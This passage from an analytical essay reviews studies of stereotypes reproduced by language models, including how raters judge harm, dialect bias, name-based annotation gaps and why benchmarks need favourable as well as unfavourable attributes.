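Suppose the main character is Jewish in 4% of all the stories whose prompts set an income, but in 14% of those whose prompts set a high income. The lift is then 14 / 4 = 3.5. The researchers kept an association only if its lift was at least 2 and it was statistically significant. They first tested whether two categories, such as income and religion, were related, and then looked for the pairs of values responsible. They made the tests stricter to account for the large number of comparisons.

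Pooling the ten languages left 784 associations that at least one model produced. Analysing each language separately brought the total to 1,580. Many are unremarkable. For example, all 23 models made a character a student more often when the character was a child.

### How people judged the harm

The researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge which associations were harmful. Each participant saw 50 associations in plain words and rated their agreement that each one reinforces a harmful stereotype, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The instructions described a harmful stereotype as a common belief about a group that could lead to prejudice or unfair treatment. An appendix describes the scale as measuring acceptability, which would reverse its meaning, but screenshots of the questionnaire show the question about harm.

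About eight people rated each association, and the researchers classed it as harmful if the median rating was 4 or more, meaning that roughly half of the raters or more agreed. Of the 784 pooled associations, 118 (15%) met this standard. A typical model produced about 200 benign associations, while the number of harmful ones ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. More capable models produced no fewer harmful associations, and if anything slightly more. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced that number, but asking them to focus on fairness did not.

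Le Jeune and colleagues call the cut-off conservative, but it is also fragile because there are so few raters. They list the link between living in the countryside and being retired as harmful, although its mean rating was 2.9, just below neutral. Seven raters who answered 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4 would produce that result. If one of them changed a 4 to a 3, the association would be classed as benign.

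A "benign" association can also be unfavourable. Five models made child characters homeless disproportionately often, but raters gave this link a mean rating of only 1.57. Few people believe that children in general are homeless, so raters probably saw no stereotype to reinforce. The study therefore separates associations by harm, and both the harmful and benign groups include pleasant and unpleasant attributes.

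### High income, in three pairings

Ten of the 23 models made high-income characters Jewish disproportionately often, with a lift of 3.5. Raters gave this association a mean score of 3.6, and it passed the cut-off for harm. The association between Jewish characters and jobs in business, finance or law also passed in both directions. Twelve models produced it when the prompt specified the job, with a lift of 8.8, and nine produced it when the prompt specified the religion.

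Raters reached this verdict even though the instructions gave them a reason to excuse flattering pairings. One example in the instructions linked being Muslim with being literate and suggested that people might consider this a positive stereotype.

The same attribute received very different ratings depending on what it was paired with:

| Attribute | Paired with | Mean harm rating | Class | Models |
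|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | A job in science or technology | 1.5 | Benign | 11 |
| High income | Owning a home | 1.7 | Benign | 23 |
| High income | Being Jewish | 3.6 | Harmful | 10 |
| A job in science or technology | Origins in sub-Saharan Africa | 1.6 | Benign | 6 |
| A job in science or technology | Origins in southern Asia | 3.6 | Harmful | 4 |
| Basic education | Being a teenager | 1.4 | Benign | 23 |
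| Basic education | Being Hindu | 4.4 | Harmful | 1 |

Jha and colleagues gave "rich" a score of −1, the lowest on SeeGULL's scale. Their raters answered a different question from those in *StereoTales*, so the ratings within *StereoTales*, which share one question and one pool of raters, are better evidence. No single score for high income would fit all three of its pairings. The three ratings average about 2.3, which would class the link with being Jewish as benign.

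The two rows about science jobs come closest to changing only the group, but they also differ in direction. For southern Asia, raters read that scientists in the stories were often South Asian. For sub-Saharan Africa, they read that African characters were often scientists. In the Jewish example, rich characters were often Jewish. The reverse, that Jewish characters were often rich, is not among the 118 harmful associations, so the finding is close to the stereotype that Jews are rich but not identical to it.

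Raters did not explain their answers. The most likely reason for the high rating is that people know how antisemites use the idea of Jewish wealth. If so, the rating reflects an unfavourable belief that the pairing itself does not mention, and under the linked-pair argument a label should reflect such beliefs. The objection to pairing South Asians with scientists is harder to explain. Raters may have been thinking of ridicule, resentment of skilled immigrants, or just the reduction of many peoples to one occupation.

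### What a score for the attribute alone misses

Harmful associations rarely involved flattering attributes. Of the 118 harmful associations, 56 involve an obvious disadvantage, such as low income, illiteracy, unemployment or poor health. Only one of the 118 involves high income, and none involve postgraduate education, good health or home ownership. A score for the attribute alone would therefore often correctly indicate whether an association is harmful. It fails where a group's history has turned an apparent advantage into an accusation, and a benchmark builder who discards every attribute with a low score would unknowingly lose those entries.

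Rating pairs takes more work than rating attributes alone. Jha and colleagues needed 5,400 judgements to cover 1,800 attributes, while Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 12,000 for 1,580 pairs. Collecting eight ratings for each of SeeGULL's 7,750 stereotypes about nationalities would take 62,000. A compromise that needs fewer ratings would be to score every attribute once, and then have people rate only the pairs that combine an inoffensive attribute with a group that has often faced hostility.

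Using language models as raters would also save money, but they tend to underrate some kinds of harm. Le Jeune and colleagues asked all 23 models the harm question and found a moderate correlation with the human ratings (0.62). On average, the models rated associations involving income or religion as less harmful than people did, and rated those involving gender as more harmful. A benchmark builder who relied on them would tend to underrate the harm of associations like the one between high income and being Jewish.

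Even rating the whole pair can miss the source of the harm. Twelve models gave Christian characters a basic education disproportionately often, and raters considered this harmful (4.2). Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that in English, the word "Christian" often leads models to write about a working-class Latin American immigrant. If so, the stereotype is about immigrants, and labeling the pair (Christians, uneducated) as harmful would identify the wrong group.

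The raters' nationality also matters. About half of the harmful associations that the models produced in particular languages appeared in at most two of the ten languages. British raters may not recognise a stereotype familiar only to speakers of Hindi or Ukrainian, so some associations classed as benign could be harmful where people read them.

### Favourable and unfavourable gender stereotypes on Reddit

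Sun's audit uses 12,000 Reddit posts about gender, race or religion in English, Spanish, French and German. Only the English posts about gender have equal numbers of positive and negative stereotypes, 500 of each, half from Canadian forums and half from Australian ones. Sun found candidate posts by searching for terms such as "caring", "capable", "emotional" and "domineering". Three annotators then decided whether each post contained a stereotype and, if so, whether it was positive or negative.

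A post stayed in only if all three annotators gave the same answer. This stage removed 46% of the remaining English posts. Some of those contained no stereotype, but the annotators may have disagreed about the valence of others. Requiring unanimity filters out disputed compliments, which are especially relevant to the linked-pair argument.

To test a model, Sun blanked out the words that reveal gender and offered two ways of filling the gaps, one of which matches the stereotype. Each model answered every item ten times. If it chose the stereotypical version *X* times, its score for the item is

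*B* = |*X* − 5| / 5

An even split scores 0, and ten identical choices score 1. Seven stereotypical choices out of ten score 0.4, and so do three out of ten. Sun calls this a measure of concentration because it captures how uneven the choices are, regardless of direction.

A model that tossed a fair coin each time would seldom get exactly five of each. On average it would miss by about 1.23 choices, so its expected score is 1.23 / 5, or 0.246. The results for the English gender items were:

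| Model | Positive stereotypes | Negative stereotypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.122 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.233 | 0.337 | 0.104 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.274 | 0.416 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.058 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.158 | 0.225 | 0.067 |
| Average | 0.200 | 0.293 | 0.093 |

All six models made more lopsided choices on the negative items. This does not show that they hold negative stereotypes more strongly, because the score ignores the direction of the choices. A model that always attached "domineering" to the expected gender would score 1, and so would a model that always avoided doing so. Developers train chat models to avoid insulting generalisations, so consistent avoidance could account for some of the difference. Sun's protocol records every choice, so reporting the average *X* for each set would show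 whether the choices leaned towards or away from the stereotypes.

The three commercial models scored oddly low, well below 0.246 on the positive items and somewhat below it on the negative ones. If a model answers independently each time, its expected score cannot fall below 0.246, and any steady preference raises it. With 500 items, luck would typically move the average by only about 0.01. The models' ten answers to each item were therefore probably not independent.

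The order of the options may explain the commercial models' low scores. Sun balanced the order, and if both orders were equally common, a model that always picked the first option would choose each gender five times out of ten and score 0, however biased it might be in other settings. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that the commercial models are fairer than the three open ones.

The positive and negative items are also different posts, with different topics and wording. When Sun divided the same 1,000 gender items by country instead of valence, the posts from Canadian forums averaged 0.200 and those from Australian forums 0.294. That gap is as large as the one between positive and negative items, which suggests how much differences between posts can affect the averages. A better test would keep the sentence and change only the attribute, for example from "caring" to "emotional".

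All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The design still improves on a single mixed score, because a reader can see that results differ between the two sets. It would be more useful with matched items and a score that shows which option the model chose.

### Whether models prefer the stereotypes that people rate worst

Beuk and Spanakis (2026) tested whether models favour the most harmful stereotypes, using *WinoQueer-NL*, a Dutch benchmark of 167 stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. If models did, benchmark builders could concentrate on those stereotypes and lose little by ignoring positive ones. In a survey, 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people judged which stereotypes from an American benchmark were familiar in the Netherlands, rated them on a version of SeeGULL's scale from −1 to 4, and contributed stereotypes of their own.

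The benchmark contains 42,906 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as gay or straight people. For each of 13 models, Beuk and Spanakis correlated a stereotype's harmfulness rating with how much higher a probability the model assigned to the sentence about the LGBTQ+ group than to the other sentence. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.12, so even the strongest explains less than 1.5% of the variation. They conclude that rated harmfulness does not predict model bias.

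That may well be right, but the test is poorly suited to detecting a relationship. Each stereotype has one rating but appears in many sentences with different names, wordings and identities. The rating cannot explain variation among those sentences, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Averaging the sentences for each stereotype first would be a fairer test. Most stereotypes were also rated around 3, which left few mild ones for comparison.

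The group being stereotyped made a much clearer difference. On average, the models favored the stereotypical sentence in 79% of pairs about non-binary people and 37% of pairs about gay people. Some of that gap may come from how common the words are, since "cisgender" is much rarer than "straight".

Beuk and Spanakis asked about offensiveness but warn that it is only a stand-in for harm. For example, participants did not find "are survivors" offensive, yet the phrase can impose a particular story on people's lives. "Are creative" also scored below 0, although a participant had reported it as a stereotype. In *StereoTales*, all 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts disproportionately often, and British raters judged that association harmful (3.9). The two panels considered much the same compliment, but the Dutch panel judged whether it was offensive, while the British panel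 judged whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype.

Makovska and colleagues, who deliberately included seemingly positive claims about Ukrainian veterans, asked about consequences instead. Seven people rated how serious it would be, from 0 to 100, if many others believed each of the 120 claims in *WarBias*. The average ratings ranged from 33 to 91. The claim that all veterans are natural leaders of civilian teams averaged 34, and the lowest-rated claim, that members of a group do not want to take part in community life, averaged 33. Dividing the claims into positive and negative would have hidden that raters considered this compliment and this mild complaint about equally serious.

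The ratings are rough, though. Each claim has only two ratings, and for 19 claims they differ by 40 points or more. Makovska and colleagues advise using the ratings to group results, not as precise weights.

MamayLM-27B, a Ukrainian model, showed no clear preference for stereotypes about veterans overall, but it preferred the stereotype 61% of the time on the Ukrainian sentences with high severity ratings. Across the six models tested, preferences did not rise steadily with severity. They were most common at the high level, but that level also contains the most claims, which makes a preference easier to detect.

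*WarBias* also avoids a problem in StereoSet, where the alternative to a compliment is often an insult. The model that wrote the sentences for *WarBias* was told not to reverse the trait or praise the group, and to explain outcomes by individual circumstances. The alternative to "veterans are natural leaders" is therefore that leadership depends on the person, which a model can favour without disparaging anyone. Makovska and colleagues did not report separate results for the seemingly positive claims, so it is unclear whether the models favoured those as much as the rest.

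### How far ratings track harm

All these ratings rest on the assumption that people can recognise a harmful stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, using mistakes in photo searches. For instance, software that labels objects in photos may label an oven in a picture of a woman when there is none.

They first asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically linked with women or men. More than half agreed on only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks. Participants also explained why they thought a link was harmful or not. Excluding answers that only repeated that the link was a stereotype, 40% of the explanations of harm were about discouraging people from something, such as men from cooking. Another 26% were about telling people what they ought to do, and only 13%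 mentioned a negative trait.

These participants were thinking about objects, not compliments, but their answers fit the evidence that praise can do harm by creating expectations. A benchmark that tests for harm only in unpleasant attributes would miss the two most common reasons they gave. Not every unflattering stereotype does harm either. An example is the common belief that children are bad drivers, which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) mention in an earlier draft, *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors*.

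Wang and colleagues then looked for effects on behaviour. They showed 600 people a page of search results with one of three kinds of mistake: stereotypical (ovens in pictures of women), reversed (ovens in pictures of men) or neutral (bowls in pictures of women). Afterwards, participants answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes, and wrote tags and captions for photos. They found no statistically significant differences between the groups, and suspect that such effects build up over many exposures. One page of mistakes is also a much weaker influence than the fake newspaper article that changed beliefs in Kay and colleagues' experiments.

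People did report that stereotypical mistakes felt worse. In two further studies, participants rated how harmful they personally found different mistakes, from 0 to 9. The table shows how much higher the stereotypical mistakes scored than the alternative:

| Participants | Compared with | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Neutral mistakes | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| 100 | Reversed mistakes | 0.28 | 0.73 | −0.16 |
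| 300 | Neutral mistakes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 300 | Reversed mistakes | About 0 | 0.25 | −0.34 |

In the smaller study, the two figures for men and the 0.28 for everyone were not statistically significant. The last row is the biggest problem for anyone who relies on ratings. Women found the stereotypical mistakes worse and men found the reversed ones worse, so the distinction appears to make no difference in the average for everyone.

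Much of the men's reaction was to errors involving things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that these ratings may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people. If so, they argue, designers should give the ratings less weight. That seems reasonable, but it means somebody has to decide which reported harms count, which can't be done from a score alone.

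*StereoTales* may have the same problem. In Le Jeune and colleagues' published list, 18 of the 118 harmful associations involve a minority sexual orientation. They include Buddhist characters who are gay and teenagers who are bisexual, each with a mean rating of 4.1. The ratings don't show why raters objected. Some may have objected to a stereotype about gay or bisexual people. Others may have felt that calling Buddhists gay insults Buddhists, which would itself be a prejudice.

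Asking raters for a short reason, as Wang and colleagues did, would help to tell these cases apart. Reporting the answers of the group concerned separately would also help, but that requires deliberately recruiting its members. Le Jeune and colleagues report their raters' gender, age, ethnicity and employment, but not their religion. About one person in 200 in Britain is Jewish, so eight raters chosen at random would usually include no Jewish person to give their view of the link between Jews and high income.

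## Whether language models reproduce the linked pairs

The psychological studies show which positive and negative stereotypes people pair, but bias benchmarks test models. If models reproduced only one half of each pair, the case for treating the two as a unit would barely apply to AI. Some researchers ask a model directly what people think of a group. Others suggest the group only through a name or dialect and record how the model judges the person. The two methods can give very different results.

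### What models answer when asked directly

For *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked three models for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 87 social groups, and sorted the answers into 14 dimensions. Warmth and competence together covered about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral, and 63% of those from Llama 3. The rest were about things such as status, beliefs, appearance, emotions and health. A benchmark that looked only for pairs of warmth and competence would therefore miss more than a third of what these models associate with groups.

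They also scored how favourable the answers were, from −1 to 1, and compared them with earlier answers from people. The first two rows of the table are the parts of competence, and the next two are the parts of warmth.

| Dimension | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3, base version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Assertiveness | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
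| Morality | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| Sociability | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Health | −0.31 | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.07 |

The two chatbots gave favourable answers on every dimension. Even their remarks about health were mildly favourable, although most of those remarks concerned poor health. The Llama 3 model, which had not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, gave neutral answers overall. That training probably explains much of the difference, though the three models differ in other ways.

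These figures are averages over all 87 groups, so they cannot show which groups have a mixed image. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* compares how 97 people and three models rated seven individual groups. The people, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 all rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence, as the stereotype content model predicts. But they also rated nonbinary people low on both dimensions and heterosexual people fairly high on both, so these two models reproduced uniform images as well as mixed ones. Only Gemini 1.5's ratings came close to a trade-off, with warmth falling as competence rose, but seven groups are too few to support a firm conclusion.

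The models also gave more positive ratings than the people did. Their averages all fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, while the people's ranged from 2 to 4. When asked for keywords about nonbinary people, participants most often wrote "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT-3.5 gave "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". But when the researchers asked for stories, the models often wrote about nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters as people who suffer. Suffering is not a fault, but the stories suggest that positive keywords are a poor guide to what a model writes in other settings.

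### Asian names in a study of 19 models

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by whether the writer seems intelligent or angry. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations to see whether a first name is enough to change the label. The newest models, such as GPT-5, date from 2025.

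Törnberg wrote 211 introductions with a blank for the name. In one of them, the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and is happy with routine. Each introduction appeared once with a White name and once with an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name of the same gender. Each group had a list of 40 names. The models then answered 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was warm, and gave about four million answers in all. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the minority name minus the share for the White name, so a gap of +0.043 means about four more "yes" answers per hundred for the minority name.

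These are some of the results for Asian names:

| Trait | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction, of 19 | Models significant singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | +0.043 | 17 | 4 |
| Creative | +0.026 | 15 | 2 |
| Sociable | −0.040 | 18 | 1 |
| Confident | −0.036 | 18 | 3 |
| Leader | −0.032 | 17 | 2 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.031 | 19 | 1 |
| Warm | −0.025 | 18 | 0 |
| Competent | −0.019 | 16 | 1 |

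This looks like the linked pair that Jha and colleagues had in mind when they put "hardworking" beside "socially awkward". It also occurs within single models. Of the 19 models, 17 rated Asian names as more intelligent and 18 rated them as less warm, so at least 16 did both.

The effects are small, however, and no single model's warmth gap was statistically significant. Across all traits and groups, 116 of 2,964 tests (about 4%) were significant after Törnberg corrected for the number of tests. The agreement between models is better evidence. If each model's gap were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 18 or more out of 19 agreeing would be about 1 in 13,000. This figure overstates the evidence because the models learned from similar text, eight of them come from OpenAI, and all of them were given the same names, so an oddity in the list could have pushed every model the same way.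 Still, chance is unlikely to explain so much agreement.

It is less clear whether the profile counts as "competent but cold". The competence scale in the first of the 2002 surveys included "intelligent", "confident" and "competent". In the models, Asian names made people seem more intelligent but less confident and less competent, and the three gaps average −0.004. By that measure, the names made people seem colder but no more competent. Törnberg instead compares the profile to the "bamboo ceiling", the barrier that keeps Asian Americans out of senior jobs even though others think they are clever. That description fits better, so praise and one of the faults paired with it can belong to the same dimension.

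### The other groups' names

The comparison with other groups weakens the case further. A dash marks a trait for which Törnberg prints no average.

| Trait | Arab names | Asian names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | +0.038 | +0.043 | – | +0.036 |
| Warm | −0.024 | −0.025 | −0.023 | – |
| Self-disciplined | −0.026 | −0.031 | −0.060 | −0.028 |
| Hireable | +0.076 | +0.030 | +0.031 | −0.001 |

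The models raised intelligence ratings by nearly the same amount for Arab, Hispanic and Asian names, and lowered warmth ratings by nearly the same amount for Arab, Asian and Black names. So "more intelligent but less warm" may reflect a general difference in how the models treat minority and White names more than any stereotype of Asians. Ratings on other traits did differ between minority groups. The models rated people with Asian names as less sociable and those with Black names as slightly more sociable (+0.017). Most models rated Asian names as more likely to belong to someone with a background in science or technology, and Hispanic names as less likely.

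Most of these profiles are mixed, but seldom in the way the theory describes. The models rated people with Hispanic names as more analytical and more nurturing, but also as poorer and worse at communicating. They rated people with Arab names as more ambitious and more emotional, but also as less angry, contrary to the usual stereotype. (The list of Arab names includes Rajesh and Alain, which may blur the result.) The profile for Black names is the closest to uniformly unfavourable, with higher scores for aggression and gossip and lower ones for ambition, confidence and self-discipline. But the models also rated people with Black names as more nurturing and more sociable, yet less warm, so results can depend heavily on the word chosen to represent a dimension.

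The exception is hireability, which all 19 models rated higher for people with Arab and Black names than for people with White names. The gap for Arab names was significant in 12 models. In earlier field experiments, employers called back fewer applicants with minority names. Törnberg suspects that developers trained the models against this well-known form of discrimination and overcorrected. The same could be true of intelligence. If so, some of the praise in these profiles comes from training against prejudice and has no natural connection to the negative traits paired with it.

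### Jewish names

In *From Myth to Model*, Gutman and Gilead (2026) give the clearest example of a model reproducing the "competent but cold" pair. They had ChatGPT-4 Turbo invent 126 Jewish and 126 non-Jewish names for Americans and write a biography of about 100 words for each. After removing the names and any mention of religion, they had models rate the characters. The models rated characters who originally had Jewish names as more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, but less likeable and community-minded. According to the Times of Israel article *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, these characters also scored lower for warmth and friendliness, and 378 people rated the biographies alongside the models.

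The human ratings followed the same pattern, which matters because a model rating its own writing might be recognising a hidden cue to the original name. The human raters had never seen the names, so they got the impression from the text itself. Examples in Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) suggest how the text conveys it. The model made Zachary Oppenheimer an ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal toll of success, and Curtis Stewart a stubborn man who brings history to life and supports the people around him. The stereotype lies in the choice of job and character, since neither biography contains an antisemitic remark. Similarly, models in *StereoTales* disproportionately made rich characters Jewish.

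According to The Jerusalem Post, the model was told to imagine itself as a novelist who is good at matching names to character traits, which is close to asking for stereotypes. Tel Aviv University explains that the model also had to give every character three positive and three negative traits, so finding both in a biography is not evidence of a link. The evidence is that, with the same instructions, the model praised characters with Jewish names more for competence and less for warmth.

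The researchers then turned the ratings into character profiles and asked models which fictional characters matched them. For the profile based on Jewish names, the models chose Walter White, a chemistry teacher turned drug lord, and Michael Corleone, a mafia boss. For the other profile, they chose Charlie Brown and Bilbo Baggins (Jeffay, 2026, *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*). The models also named Jews as a group associated with the first set of traits, but only after the researchers told them that the study was about prejudice. This answer shows that the models can reproduce the stereotype, but it is weaker evidence that they apply it unprompted.

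Gutman and Gilead conclude that traits which look harmless or even admirable one at a time can add up to an old prejudice. "Organised", "assertive" and "self-controlled" would each pass a test of offensiveness, so a benchmark that scores one attribute at a time would detect no prejudice in the traits attributed to Zachary Oppenheimer.

### Praise for the group, contempt for its dialect

Models can produce the favourable and unfavourable halves of the stereotype of Black Americans in response to different cues. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed 12 models short texts in African American English and in standard American English. Many of the texts were paired by meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers measured which adjectives from the Princeton trait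 lists each model was more likely to use for the speaker. In a separate test, they asked the models about African Americans explicitly.

When they named the group, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant". When they used only the dialect, the strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". To see where the split came from, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included people's ratings of its answers. The scores show how favourable the top adjectives were, from −2 to 2:

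| What the model responded to | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| The dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the first row was statistically significant and the change in the second was not. This result fits the idea that developers trained out the insults they could see, though successive models can also differ in other ways. The pattern resembles how people describe someone to an acquaintance by mentioning strengths and omitting faults.

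The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. The jobs they associated with the dialect included singer, musician and comedian, which fit a favourable stereotype.

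This is a different kind of link from the one in the stereotype content model. Nothing suggests that "brilliant" implies "lazy", or that the models associate African Americans with being able but cold. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested for warmth and competence directly. It trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from the internal activity of three small open models whether the writer of a message seemed warm and whether the writer seemed competent. Texts in the dialect scored lower on competence and, less strongly, on warmth, so neither dimension showed a compensating positive stereotype.

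The probes may partly detect informal spelling, because the models had written many of the "incompetent" training messages with mistakes. When a user asked for the model's impression of them, the models answered "warm" and "competent" so often that their answers matched the intended traits only about half the time, roughly as often as guessing would.

### Retests on newer models

Törnberg repeated the dialect test on the same 19 models, using 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of short, angry or frustrated messages. Set beside the results for names, the split is still there:

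| Question about the text or writer | Gap for Black names | Gap for the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Poor | +0.005 | +0.078 |

Every model rated a person as more hireable if they had a Black name and less hireable if they used the dialect. An employer who audited any of these models using names alone would conclude that it favoured Black applicants.

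The largest gap, for professionalism, is the hardest to interpret because many people use "professional" to mean "in standard English". The gap for intelligence (−0.179, significant in 11 models) is smaller but better evidence of prejudice, since the two versions had the same content. Some models were far worse than average. Llama 4 Maverick associated the dialect introductions with prison in 22% of its answers, and the standard English introductions in none.

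In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) retested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets. All three rated tweets in the dialect lower on favourable traits, such as articulate and polite, and higher on unfavourable ones. The differences generally grew when a model received both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect rose by about half. Side-by-side comparison may also have enlarged Törnberg's gaps, since the models in that study received the texts in mixed batches of ten.

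People in the compensation experiments, who also compared two groups side by side, tended to credit the less competent group with more warmth. The models instead rated the tweets in the dialect as less intelligent, ruder and more aggressive, which is closer to a reverse halo effect. The comparison is inexact because the models were judging tweets and the people were judging groups, but compensation could have appeared in this setting.

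When Kondapally and colleagues labelled each tweet with the name of its dialect, the bias often became stronger in side-by-side comparisons. This seems to contradict the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models became complimentary when asked about African Americans. The results probably differ because naming a dialect is not the same as naming a people. Developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans without teaching them to respect African American English.

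Training can narrow these gaps, but unreliably. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. The gap shrank for six of the 12 traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but for only four when it saw both together.

### What a benchmark of insults would miss

In 2024, GPT-4 would have scored very well on a benchmark that paired "African Americans" with "lazy", "stupid" and "aggressive" but with no favourable attributes. Adding "brilliant" would have shown that the model still generalised about the group, but in a flattering way. A further test that identified speakers only by their dialect would have shown that the model no longer praised them.

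Favourable words also help find prejudice in the dialect tests. The biggest gaps in Törnberg's study were on "professional", "educated" and "hireable". Those for unfavourable words were smaller, such as 0.153 for anger and 0.091 for toxicity. The difference is starker with Asian names. The average gaps for gossip, poverty, prison and drug use were all 0.005 or less, so a test built on those four would have found almost nothing. The study found the stereotype of coldness because it asked whether people were warm and sociable, and counted the models' "no" answers.

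Asking about favourable traits also has a practical advantage. Models often refuse to answer questions about unfavourable traits, such as whether someone is stupid, but may still say whether that person is intelligent. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* had the models rate groups only on favourable words for this reason. Törnberg attributes the missing answers from Google's models in the dialect test to such refusals.

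Keeping favourable attributes is not enough, because a benchmark that always names the group would record favourable associations but miss judgements of dialect. A better test would measure the same attribute twice, once by naming the group and once by using its dialect. For "hireable", it would report +0.031 for the name and −0.305 for the dialect separately, since averaging them would hide the difference.
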